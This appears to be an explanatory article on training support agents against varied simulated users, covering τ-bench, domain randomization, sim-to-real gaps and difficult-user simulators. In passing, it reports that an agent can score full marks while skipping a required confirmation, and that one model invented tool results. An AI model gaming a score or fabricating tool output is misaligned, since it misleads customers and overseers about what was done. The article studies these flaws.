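# Training interactive AI systems against populations of diverse simulated users

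## What simulated users are for, and the idea of varying them

A user simulator is a program that plays the user in a conversation with an AI system. It is usually a large language model following written instructions. Developers use simulators to test chatbots and support agents and, increasingly, to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well. A system trained this way learns to handle the simulated users it trained with, but real people may be quite different. One proposed remedy is to train against a population of simulated users who differ in their goals, expertise, language, patience and honesty, in the hope that real people will fall within the range covered in training. Roboticists tried the idea first, varying simulated camera images and physics, and called it domain randomization.

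### A support agent for an online shop

An online shop's support agent, for example, talks to customers in a chat window. It looks up their orders and can cancel, change, return or exchange them by calling functions in the shop's software, which researchers call tools, and it must follow the shop's rules. In reinforcement learning, such an agent is called a policy, meaning a rule, here a language model, that picks the next reply or tool call based on the conversation so far.

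*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a shop of this kind as a test bed, with 15 tools, a written rulebook, 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In the original version, GPT-4 played the customers. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The rulebook allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. According to her instruction, which the agent never receives, she will take whichever option saves her more money and wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

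When the conversation ends, a program scores it without a human judge. The program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state (the bottle marked for return and nothing else changed) and checks that the agent's messages contained both amounts. The score is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise, whatever course the conversation took. Yao and colleagues concede that the check is incomplete, since an agent that files the return without first asking Mei to confirm breaks a rule in the rulebook and still scores 1.

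τ-bench also measures consistency, the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of *k* attempts at the same task. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task in all eight attempts was only about 25%. Although these scores are now out of date, the drop is still instructive because the customer's instruction and the starting database were identical in all eight attempts, and only the wording of the conversation varied.

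*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a mobile-phone company whose customers have tools of their own. The simulated customer can look at the phone's status bar or switch off airplane mode, and the agent has to talk them through these steps. Researchers who train agents evaluate them on the two benchmarks, as in *MUA-RL* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while talking with users. According to *J-tau* (2026), which brings the format to Japanese, the benchmark family remains centred on English, and some of its tasks are still unsolvable or lack a single correct outcome.

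### One training episode

Reinforcement learning often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of attempts, and the early ones are bad, so an agent trained on the shop's real customers would start by canceling the wrong orders. Real people are also slow and expensive to recruit. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, Barres and colleagues paid on average $0.059 per conversation for the simulated customer and $0.086 for the agent. At that price, simulating the customers for 100,000 practice conversations would cost about $5,900. A simulated Mei Davis can also return the same water bottle forty times, which matters because some training algorithms compare several attempts at one task.

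An episode is one complete practice conversation. The training program picks a task, resets the database and gives the user simulator its instruction. The simulator writes the customer's opening message. The policy then either calls a tool and receives the result, or replies to the customer. After each reply, the simulator uses the instruction and the conversation so far to write the customer's next message. This continues until the simulator sends a stop signal or the conversation reaches a length limit, and then the program computes the score. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make replies from high-scoring conversations more probable and replies from low-scoring ones less probable. In the simplest setup, the simulator's weights don't change.

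The policy starts as a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text. Developers call further training on narrower material fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples that somebody else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it gets only scores for its own attempts.

Many conversations have no database to check at the end. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained general assistants on requests such as rewriting a text, and had two language models grade each finished conversation from 0 to 10. The graders received a summary of what the user wanted, which the assistant did not see. The researchers capped conversations at five user messages, which covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT.

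### The user as the environment

The notation of Suh and colleagues makes the setting exact. Write u₁ for the user's first message, a₁ for the policy's first reply, and so on. At turn *t* the policy has before it the observation

oₜ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ)

and nothing more. The user's intent, *z*, is hidden. The policy chooses a reply aₜ, and the user's next message is then a random draw from a distribution that depends on everything so far and on the intent:

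uₜ₊₁ ∼ P(uₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ, z).

In reinforcement learning, the rule that determines what happens after each action is called the environment's transition function. In a computer game this is the game's code, and in a conversation it is the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions in text, accordingly puts a user's reply in the same class as a web page or terminal output.

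The shop's environment consists of a database and a simulated customer. The database responds to a tool call in a fixed way, set by a few lines of Python, while the customer responds differently each time. Barres and colleagues, whose simulated customers can take actions as well as talk, model the whole interaction as a two-player game. Each player sees only part of a shared world, and the score depends on the state they reach together.

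In this view, replacing real customers with simulated ones changes how the training environment responds to the agent. Suh and colleagues argue that a language model playing a user is a nearly deterministic transition function because its messages are predictable, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how well a policy does with simulated users and how well it does with real ones. If the shop's agent resolved 90 of 100 simulated requests and 70 of 100 real ones, the gap would be 20 points. Theorists sometimes use a stricter standard. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), for example, compares policies with the best one possible in the real environment. Nobody knows how well that policy would do with human customers.

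Before large language models were used to simulate users, dialogue researchers had noticed that training with a single simulator narrows what a system can handle. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, trained six restaurant-search systems, each on a different simulator, and tested every system against all six. The system trained on a rule-based simulator with template sentences succeeded in 97.5% of conversations with that simulator, but in 54% with one that followed the same kind of rules and took its sentences from recorded dialogues.

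### Domain randomization

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a neural network to locate an object on a table from one camera image, so that a robot could pick it up. Training such a network takes many images labeled with the object's true position. Labeled photographs take a lot of work to collect. A graphics program can produce any number of labeled images, but they do not look like photographs. One existing approach made the graphics more realistic. Tobin and colleagues instead used crude graphics and varied how the images looked.

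For every training image, they randomly chose the textures of the table, floor, robot and objects, each a flat colour, a gradient or a checker pattern. They also randomised the number and position of the lights and scattered 0 to 10 irrelevant objects on the table. They moved the simulated camera within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box, tilted it by up to 0.1 radians and changed its field of view by up to 5%. They hypothesised that with enough variety "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

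Although the network had trained on no real images of the task, it located real objects to within 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell markedly when the training images contained fewer than 1,000 different textures. Varying the colours, lights and camera also did little to prepare the network for irrelevant objects on the table. When the researchers left such objects out of training, the average error on a real table that had them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

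Unlike an image, a customer responds to what the system does, so a closer precedent for varying simulated users is *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), which varied how the simulated world responds to a robot's actions. The policy learned to push an object with a robotic arm entirely in simulation, under physics that kept changing, and then did about as well on the real arm.

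The mathematics is short. Let ξ stand for one setting of everything that varies, such as the masses of the robot's links and how strongly its joints resist motion. Let ν(ξ) be the probability of drawing that setting and J(π, ξ) the average score of policy π under it. Domain randomization draws a fresh ξ at the start of every episode, keeps it fixed until the episode ends, and looks for the policy that maximises the average

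ν(ξ₁) · J(π, ξ₁) + ν(ξ₂) · J(π, ξ₂) + …

*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) gives the same objective in slightly different symbols.

The same applies to the shop, where one ξ might describe a customer who wants to return a bottle, writes in Spanish, has lost the order number, and gives up after three questions. Each entry in ξ is an axis of variation, and the possible settings together with their probabilities are the population. In one experiment, Suh and colleagues did a simple version of this by giving each simulated user a randomly chosen description, known as a persona, such as "Be Impatient: Expect fast, to-the-point answers".

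One theoretical result from robotics also applies to simulated users. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) models training as a problem in which one environment is drawn at random from a set at the start of each episode. It emphasizes that the policy needs memory, because the policy isn't told which environment was drawn and can only infer it from the history of the episode. A robot controller may have to be given this memory, but a language model already works from the whole conversation, so it can use a customer's first two curt answers to anticipate the third.

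### Where the analogy strains

Changing a simulated customer can change the correct answer, whereas changing friction leaves a robot's task the same. Yao and colleagues had this problem even though their customers were not meant to vary. If the instruction omitted a payment method, the simulated customer could name a different card on each run, which led to a different final database. They rewrote instructions until only one outcome was possible, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. Anyone who makes Mei Davis impatient or confused has to make sure that she still wants to return the same bottle, or else work out a new correct answer for each version of her.

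Customers also react to the system being trained. A table's friction stays the same as a robot learns to push, but a customer's mood in the fifth message depends on the first four replies, which change during training. Suh and colleagues list keeping the simulator realistic as the policy changes as an open problem. Their best simulator was trained on conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so it can only extrapolate to how people would answer an assistant that behaves differently. Robot simulators have a milder version of the problem, since a policy can reach situations where the simulated physics is wrong.

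Tobin and colleagues placed their simulated camera roughly where the real one stood and varied its position by a few centimetres, but a trait like patience has no comparable unit for setting a range. Barres and colleagues gave their simulated phone customers either an "Easy" persona, a 41-year-old office administrator who follows instructions calmly, a "Hard" persona, a 64-year-old retired librarian who is easily flustered, or no persona. Agents generally did better with the Easy persona than with the Hard one, as intended, but with no persona they did about as badly as with the Hard one, or worse. The default therefore does not fall midway between Easy and Hard, and the labels do not show where real customers would fall.

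Finally, careless variation does more harm with simulated users than with images. Absurd textures did Tobin's network no harm because the position attached to each image was exact, however odd the picture, but an absurd simulated customer makes the training worse. In *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021), who cite domain randomization as a precedent, created varied users by training several neural networks, each from a different random start, to imitate one hand-written simulator. They warn that these users' mistakes quickly spread into the policy, so they let the networks take over only for short stretches of a conversation.

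Simulators built on large language models make mistakes too. Human annotators reviewed 50 retail conversations for Barres and colleagues and found errors by the simulated customer in 20 of them. In 6 of those, the error made the task impossible to complete. Among 50 phone-company conversations, where the customer's tools limit what can go wrong, 8 had errors and 3 were impossible to complete as a result. In training, a policy would score zero in these impossible conversations however well it had behaved.

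## Measuring how a single simulator differs from real users

Before varying the shop's simulated customers, a developer has to know what the present ones get wrong. The developer can find out directly by giving real people the same tasks with the same agent and comparing the conversations. Two research groups published such comparisons in 2026, both using τ-bench.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

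For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each participant read the kind of instruction that τ-bench normally gives its simulated customer, then played that customer in a chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks (115 from the shop, 50 from an airline), for a total of 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. Eighteen were commercial models, nine had openly available weights, and other researchers had fine-tuned the remaining four to imitate users or play characters.

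The researchers computed about twenty simple measures from the customers' messages and sorted them into four behavioural dimensions:

- communication style, such as the length of messages and how many contain a polite word (D1);
- information, such as how many order numbers and similar identifiers a message contains, and how much of the customer's text comes in the first two messages (D2);
- clarification, such as expressions of doubt, questions and pushback (D3);
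- reaction to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan (D4).

For each measure, let M be the simulator's average and H the average for people. The score is 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H), which is 100 when the two are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For example, GPT-4o used a polite word in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o's politeness score is about 48. Each dimension's score, D1 to D4, is the average of the scores for its measures.

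Two more components cover outcomes and feedback. For outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, took the gap in each band between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. This average is the expected calibration error, or ECE. For feedback, the participants filled in a survey about how the conversation went, and language models answered the same questions. The component, Eval, is 100 minus the average disagreement as a percentage of the scale. The User-Sim Index, or USI, is the plain average of the six:

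USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

When the researchers compared groups of human participants with one another, the index came to 92.7 out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the four fine-tuned models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 72.1. Simulators did worst on communication style, where the best one scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4. Five of the simulators ranked in largely the same order when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the agent.

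A developer should look at the index's components as well as the total. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a calibration error of 0.086, close to the 0.081 between groups of people, but its overall index was only 61.9. The agent succeeded about as often with this simulator as with people at each level of difficulty, although the conversations were quite different. That difference matters in training, which adjusts the policy's replies to the conversations it has had.

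The measures match words and patterns, which makes some of them crude. The dimension for reactions to errors counts every frustrated message, even if the agent had not just made a mistake. The participants were also role-playing, so they had no money at stake when, for example, they asked for a refund.

### Easy mode

Zhou and colleagues say these differences together create an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

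In one of the shop tasks, the user had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account and asked again, so the participant tried a user ID. When the agent later asked which order it was, the participant wasn't sure. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. Once the agent had found the order, GPT-4o confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message. The simulated conversation took three turns, compared with eight for the human one.

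Other conversations showed a similar pattern. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o changed its plan or offered an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, who were more inclined to complain. An agent trained only with simulated customers like these gets little practice at drawing out missing details or calming someone down.

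Newer models playing the user make the agent's task even easier, according to *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). On τ-bench, an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three frontier models played the user. This gap of about 20 points may be somewhat overstated. The human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and if *MIMESIS* reused it, part of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

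Simulators can also make an agent succeed less often than it does with real users. With two small general-purpose models as users, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the agent's success rate was 16.0 and 14.9 points below the human figure. In tests by Phan and colleagues, simulators trained for the role were within 10.3 points of the human figure. A low success rate doesn't make a simulator realistic, though. The four fine-tuned models in the study by Zhou and colleagues also produced lower success rates than people did, which the researchers attributed to the models' trouble following task instructions.

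Simulated feedback is also too generous. GPT-5.1's ratings exceeded the participants' by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for its overall performance. An assistant trained on grades from language models, as Suh and colleagues' was, may therefore be rewarded for behavior that people would rate lower. τ-bench's automatic score often disagrees with people's judgments in both directions. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that it scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that it scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Some of these disagreements are legitimate, since a customer can be unhappy with a correct refusal, but they mean that a policy can raise its score without satisfying customers more.

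### Errors by task and by speaker

An agent's measured success rate can change with the model that simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) ran all 115 τ-bench shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This 9-point spread is as large as many claimed improvements between agents. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen τ-bench in its training data, and the study could not separate the effect of that exposure from that of its greater ability.

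The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant worked through four of 18 shop tasks, with names and personality descriptions removed from the instructions. To choose the 18 tasks, the researchers had run each candidate five times with GPT-4o in both roles, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five.

This design fixes the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the gap was much larger at individual levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with 39.0%. The simulator overstated the difficulty of hard tasks and understated that of moderate ones, and these errors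 largely cancelled out in the overall average. The calibration error, in which they do not cancel, was 15.1 points.

Part of this pattern may be chance. If the agent has a 20% chance of completing a task with a simulated customer, it will still fail all five trial runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the task will be counted as impossible. A second round with the same simulator would therefore have shown some successes on the "0%" tasks too. Without such a round, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the simulator.

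The comparison between groups is less exposed to this problem, because all groups worked from the same 18 tasks and the same labels.

| Participants | Agent's success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
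| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

Speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, got worse service from the agent, and the simulator also represented them less accurately. The difference in success between the two dialects remained statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, where AAVE speakers succeeded 33.4% of the time and speakers of the other dialect 52.1%, although that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The differences between countries were not significant. The study compared white speakers of one dialect with Black speakers of the other, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences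 between the two groups.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with human customers. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, while the customer alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%. A developer who saw only simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes with the shop's tools, even though failures with human customers more often happened because the customer misunderstood or left something out.

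Rewriting a simulator's instructions can reduce some differences from real users and increase others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to use polite words sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 6.2 for Indians and 4.2 for Kenyans, but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians. Zhou and colleagues tried a broader instruction on 50 tasks, asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on these tasks. But expressions of doubt, which had been close to the rate for people at 7%, rose to 13%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

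### Reactions to a bad agent

All of these comparisons used a reasonably competent agent, but a policy early in training may behave worse than any assistant in the simulator's training data. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in *ConvApparel*, describe a test of how simulators react to such an agent. They and their co-authors at Google built the test around shopping for clothes.

Without telling the participants, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of two shopping assistants. One was helpful. The other was instructed to be slightly off-topic and confusing. It also misread keywords in subtle ways and used a deliberately degraded search engine. The dataset has more than 4,000 conversations. Afterwards, participants reviewed their conversations and reported how satisfied and how frustrated they had been at every turn, and how likely they were to buy. These ratings show how people's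 mood changes when an assistant performs poorly.

The team then tested three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions. The second also received examples of similar human conversations at each turn. The third was a fine-tuned user model, a language model trained on the participants' side of the conversations. In the decisive test, which the researchers call counterfactual validation, the second and third simulators learned only from conversations with the helpful assistant and then had to talk to the unhelpful one.

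The simulator given only instructions stayed polite and patient, unlike the participants. The two that had learned from human conversations showed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, as people had, although they had no examples of a bad assistant. A classifier trained to distinguish human from simulated conversations still identified nearly all the simulated ones, even those from the fine-tuned model, whose grammar was too good and turn-taking too regular.

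The participants were paid contractors, and the researchers had told them they were using a prototype that might perform poorly, so real shoppers may react more strongly. Meshi and Goldman also leave open how realistic a simulator has to be for training, since they had not yet trained an assistant against these simulators and tested it on people.

### How small differences add up

A customer's reply depends on everything said before it, so an unrealistic reply early on affects the rest of the conversation. For example, an agent will say goodbye if a simulated customer accepts an incorrect refund, but a real customer would have argued. If a simulator has a 95% chance of reacting as a person would at each turn, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of its ten-turn conversations are realistic throughout.

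Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, put a limit on the damage. Take a fixed policy and a conversation of *n* turns. Let δ₁ be the difference at the first turn between the simulator's distribution of next messages and that of real users, given the same conversation so far, and δ₂ the difference at the second turn, and so on. Each δ adds up the differences in probability over all possible messages, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. If the policy can gain or lose at most R at any one turn, its average total with real users, Jᵣ, and with simulated ones, Jₛ, satisfy

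|Jᵣ − Jₛ| ≤ R · [n · δ₁ + (n − 1) · δ₂ + … + 1 · δₙ].

Each δ is multiplied by the number of turns it can still affect. A difference at the first turn counts *n* times, because it changes the conversation that all later rewards depend on, and a difference at the last turn counts once. If δ is the same at every turn, the bracket equals δ · n(n + 1)/2, which is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten. Doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the limit, so Wang and colleagues say that the error grows quadratically.

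The limit grows more slowly for the shop's agent, because the quadratic term comes from adding up rewards at every turn and this agent gets a single score at the end. The same derivation then gives a limit of R · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ), which grows in proportion to the conversation's length. This is still a worst case and a poor estimate of the actual gap. Two people who mean the same thing rarely type the same words, so if δ compares exact wording, it is close to 2 for any simulator and the limit is too high to rule anything out.

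Wang and colleagues also trained policies against a simulator they had fine-tuned to be more realistic, with good results. But the fine-tuning conversations came from a larger language model playing the user, so their experiments do not show how much the simulator differed from real users.

### A check to run before training

The shop's developer can combine these methods into a check of the simulator and repeat it whenever the simulator or the agent changes.

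1. Choose tasks that cover every kind of request and a range of difficulty. Have several people attempt each one with a frozen version of the agent, and run the simulator on each task equally often. Log every message and tool call, the number of turns, the final score, who ended the conversation, and a short rating from the customer. Ask the human participants about their language, age and experience with chatbots. Following the advice of Zhou and colleagues, use some of the human conversations to improve the simulator and keep others, from different people, to test it.

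2. Cut the human conversations off before each customer message and have the simulator write the next one. This shows where it first departs from people, before the differences have had a chance to build up. Then compare complete conversations, including some with a deliberately bad agent.

3. For each conversation, compute message length, the share of very short and of polite messages, the identifiers given in the first two messages, and the rates of doubt, questions, pushback, frustration and changes of plan. Compare success rates by difficulty and by group of speakers. Compare one half of the human participants with the other half too, because a simulator cannot be expected to match people better than people match each other.

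4. For each measure, look at the spread as well as the average.

The last step is necessary because the behavioural scores in the User-Sim Index compare averages. A simulator whose simulated customers all used a polite word in exactly 15.3% of their messages would get a perfect politeness score, even though some real customers never say please and others say it often.

Suppose the simulated customer averages between 12 and 15 words per message across 20 runs of the air purifier task. If 20 people on the same task average between 3 and 9 words, they all write less than the simulator, so its average is wrong. A better instruction or some fine-tuning might correct it. If the people range from 3 to 30 words, some write less than the simulator and others write more. Its average may be right, but it varies too little, and no single shift will make it fit everyone. The politeness instruction that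 improved the match for Indian participants and worsened it for Nigerians is a sign of this second problem. A policy trained on such a narrow range can overfit to it, a failure known as simulator collapse.

The comparison needs enough people per task. Zhou and colleagues had three, which is enough to estimate overall averages but too few to measure the spread within a task well. A developer with so few can subtract each task's average from the values for its conversations, then pool the tasks to estimate the spread.

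An evaluation should also measure variation between customers separately from variation within one conversation. A simulator that randomly writes three words in one message and thirty in the next may match real users' overall distribution of message lengths without producing a single terse customer. A policy can learn to anticipate a terse customer's needs only if that customer stays terse for the rest of the conversation.

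## Choosing how the simulated users should differ

The main differences to consider between simulated customers are their goals, expertise, language or dialect, patience, willingness to share information, and honesty. A developer can vary most of these without changing what the agent ought to do, so the automatic score stays valid. Goals and honesty need more care because changing them can require a new correct answer.

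### Keeping the task the same

A task in the shop consists of a goal, the facts the customer knows and the correct final database. A task-preserving variation changes how the customer behaves and leaves these three as they were. Write g for the goal, f for the facts, m for the customer's manner and y for the correct outcome. For any two manners m and m′ that the developer uses, the rule is

y(g, f, m) = y(g, f, m′).

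The program can then check every version of Mei Davis, curt or chatty, against the same database. If her manner changed the right answer but the database stayed the same, the program would score correct behaviour as 0, and training would push the policy away from it.

The correct outcome must also remain reachable. Suppose the agent needs four facts and the customer leaves after three questions. This is a fair test of efficient questioning if the customer will give two facts in one reply, but no policy can succeed if the customer gives only one fact per reply.

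*τ-Rec-Books* (2026) illustrates the rule clearly. A simulated reader wants a book that meets several requirements, and a tag on each requirement determines whether the reader states it at the start, gives it when asked, or never states it. The three test conditions differ only in these tags, and the right books are the same in all three, so any consistent difference in an agent's success comes from how much the reader discloses.

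### Goals

Varying the goal deliberately changes the task, so each goal needs its own correct outcome. *HoosierHelp* (2026), a test of agents that help people find social services, gives each simulated user one or two needs. In some cases, no service meets the user's initial conditions, and the user reveals an acceptable alternative only if the agent asks about relaxing a condition. Each final set of conditions matches exactly one service, so the score is unambiguous.

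In the shop, a customer might want a bottle refunded to a gift card and a chair refunded to a credit card, and the agent has to send each refund to the right card. Another customer might ask to exchange a lamp for a blue one that is out of stock. A good agent asks whether a different colour would do before reporting that the exchange is impossible.

### Expertise, language and dialect

A customer who knows little about online shopping may not know what an order number is or where to find it, and may use the wrong word for what they want ("cancel" for a parcel that has already arrived). The agent has to explain, ask for one thing at a time, and look up whatever it can itself, which an experienced customer would find slow.

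Barres and colleagues' "Easy" and "Hard" phone customers differed in more than skill. *AgentWorld* (2026), a tool for testing agents against varied personalities, allows a narrower comparison. A developer can add a trait such as tech-savviness, set it at one of five levels from very low to very high, and run the same task at each level. This measures how the trait affects an existing agent. Testing whether training with less experienced customers improves the result would require training two policies on the same tasks, with customer expertise varied for only one of them.

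Language changes more than the wording of the replies. If a customer writes in Spanish about a "botella de agua", the agent has to match the phrase to an English entry in the catalogue, make its tool calls in the database's terms, and answer in Spanish. If a customer writes in a dialect, the agent should understand the request without making the customer rephrase it, but need not imitate the dialect. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English less well, which is a reason to include dialect among the ways simulated users differ. Because they tested a finished agent and did not train one, their result does not establish that practice with simulated speakers would close the gap.

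### Impatience and other difficult behaviour

More detailed evidence exists for how customers behave than for who they are. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, drew on marketing research about difficult customers and on logs of people talking with chatbots, and simulated four behaviours:

- Unavailable requests: the user asks for something the agent's tools cannot do, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.
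- Digressions: the user brings up unrelated topics, and complains if the agent ignores them.
- Impatience: the user may get angry when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information and still hasn't finished. Each such event makes anger more likely, and an angry user stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.
- Incomplete messages: the user writes a few words ("Book train, 2") or sends a message half-typed ("I want to res").

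To preserve the task, the researchers split each goal into separate pieces of information, and a language model ticked off each piece as the simulated user mentioned it. If the user was about to leave with pieces missing, the simulator added them to the message. A second check stopped the user from leaving before the agent had acted. When users made the unavailable requests, they asked the agent to meet them only if it could, so the correct database did not change. A model then checked every conversation for missing information, and the researchers reran those that failed. In one count, 37 of 1,230 conversations failed, and about half of those were false alarms.

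Shim and colleagues then ran five agents on 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking restaurants, hotels, trains and taxis, and on 157 tasks from τ-bench, four times each. These are the success rates on τ-bench, in percent:

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digressions | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
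| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Across both benchmarks, digressions reduced agents' success rates by an average of 29.1% relative to their rates with cooperative users. The average reduction was 17.7% for incomplete messages, 12.3% for unavailable requests and 10.6% for impatience. The models are no longer current, so the relative sizes of these reductions matter more than the exact figures.

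Agents failed in different ways with each user behaviour. With digressing users, they more often left out a required change to the database, which GPT-4.1-mini did 243 times on τ-bench, compared with 176 times with cooperative users. Some of these extra failures come from the test's rules, since each agent had only 30 steps per conversation and every ignored digression brought a complaint that could use up more of them. A real customer might let the subject go. With impatient users, all five agents apologised more, and GPT-4.1-mini's share of apologetic messages on τ-bench rose from 2% to 12%. When users requested something unavailable, Qwen3-235B invented tool results more often on MultiWOZ, 1.13 times per conversation instead of 0.33. Incomplete messages hurt agents more on MultiWOZ, where they had to look up how each tool worked and often guessed instead.

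The shop's agent therefore needs to respond differently to each behaviour. It should answer a digression in a sentence and return to the order. It should decline an impossible request once and complete the rest. With an impatient customer, one apology is enough, but the agent must still ask for the confirmation the rulebook requires. If a message reads "return the bott", the agent should ask which item the customer means before filing anything.

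The researchers also removed the tool that transfers a customer to a human employee, along with the eight tasks where using it was correct. In an earlier trial of 240 conversations per type of user, GPT-4.1-mini had transferred 17 cooperative users, 58 who made unavailable requests and 87 impatient ones. A real shop would probably keep such a tool, and its agent might then respond to impatience mainly by transferring the customer. The small drops for impatience in the table don't capture this.

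Two user behaviours together can lower an agent's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. On τ-bench, impatience alone lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.4 points and digressions alone lowered it by 6.0, but users who did both lowered it by 11.7. Impatience and incomplete messages had almost no effect separately, but together they lowered the score by 7.4 points.

Shim and colleagues also tested whether training with varied users helps. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations. When trained only on conversations with cooperative users, it succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users, 61.2% of users with unavailable requests and 73.0% of users who sent incomplete messages. They trained a second version on the same number of conversations, 40% with cooperative users and 15% with each of the other four types. Its success rates were higher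 for all three groups, at 93.5%, 85.7% and 78.4%. Doubling the share of incomplete messages to 30% raised success with those users to 82.3%, but results with most of the others slipped and the overall average stayed about the same. The models learned by imitating successful conversations, without reinforcement learning, and the test users came from the same simulator as the training users. The results show that the model can learn these skills without losing others, but not that the skills carry over to conversations with people.

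*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2025) extends τ-bench with τ-Trait, a test suite whose simulated users are impatient, confused, skeptical or incoherent. It covers an airline, a shop, a phone company and a telehealth service. If a skeptical customer doubts that a refund has gone through, the agent should quote the amount and the order's status without undoing a correct action. With an incoherent customer, the agent should restate the request in one sentence and ask the customer to confirm it.

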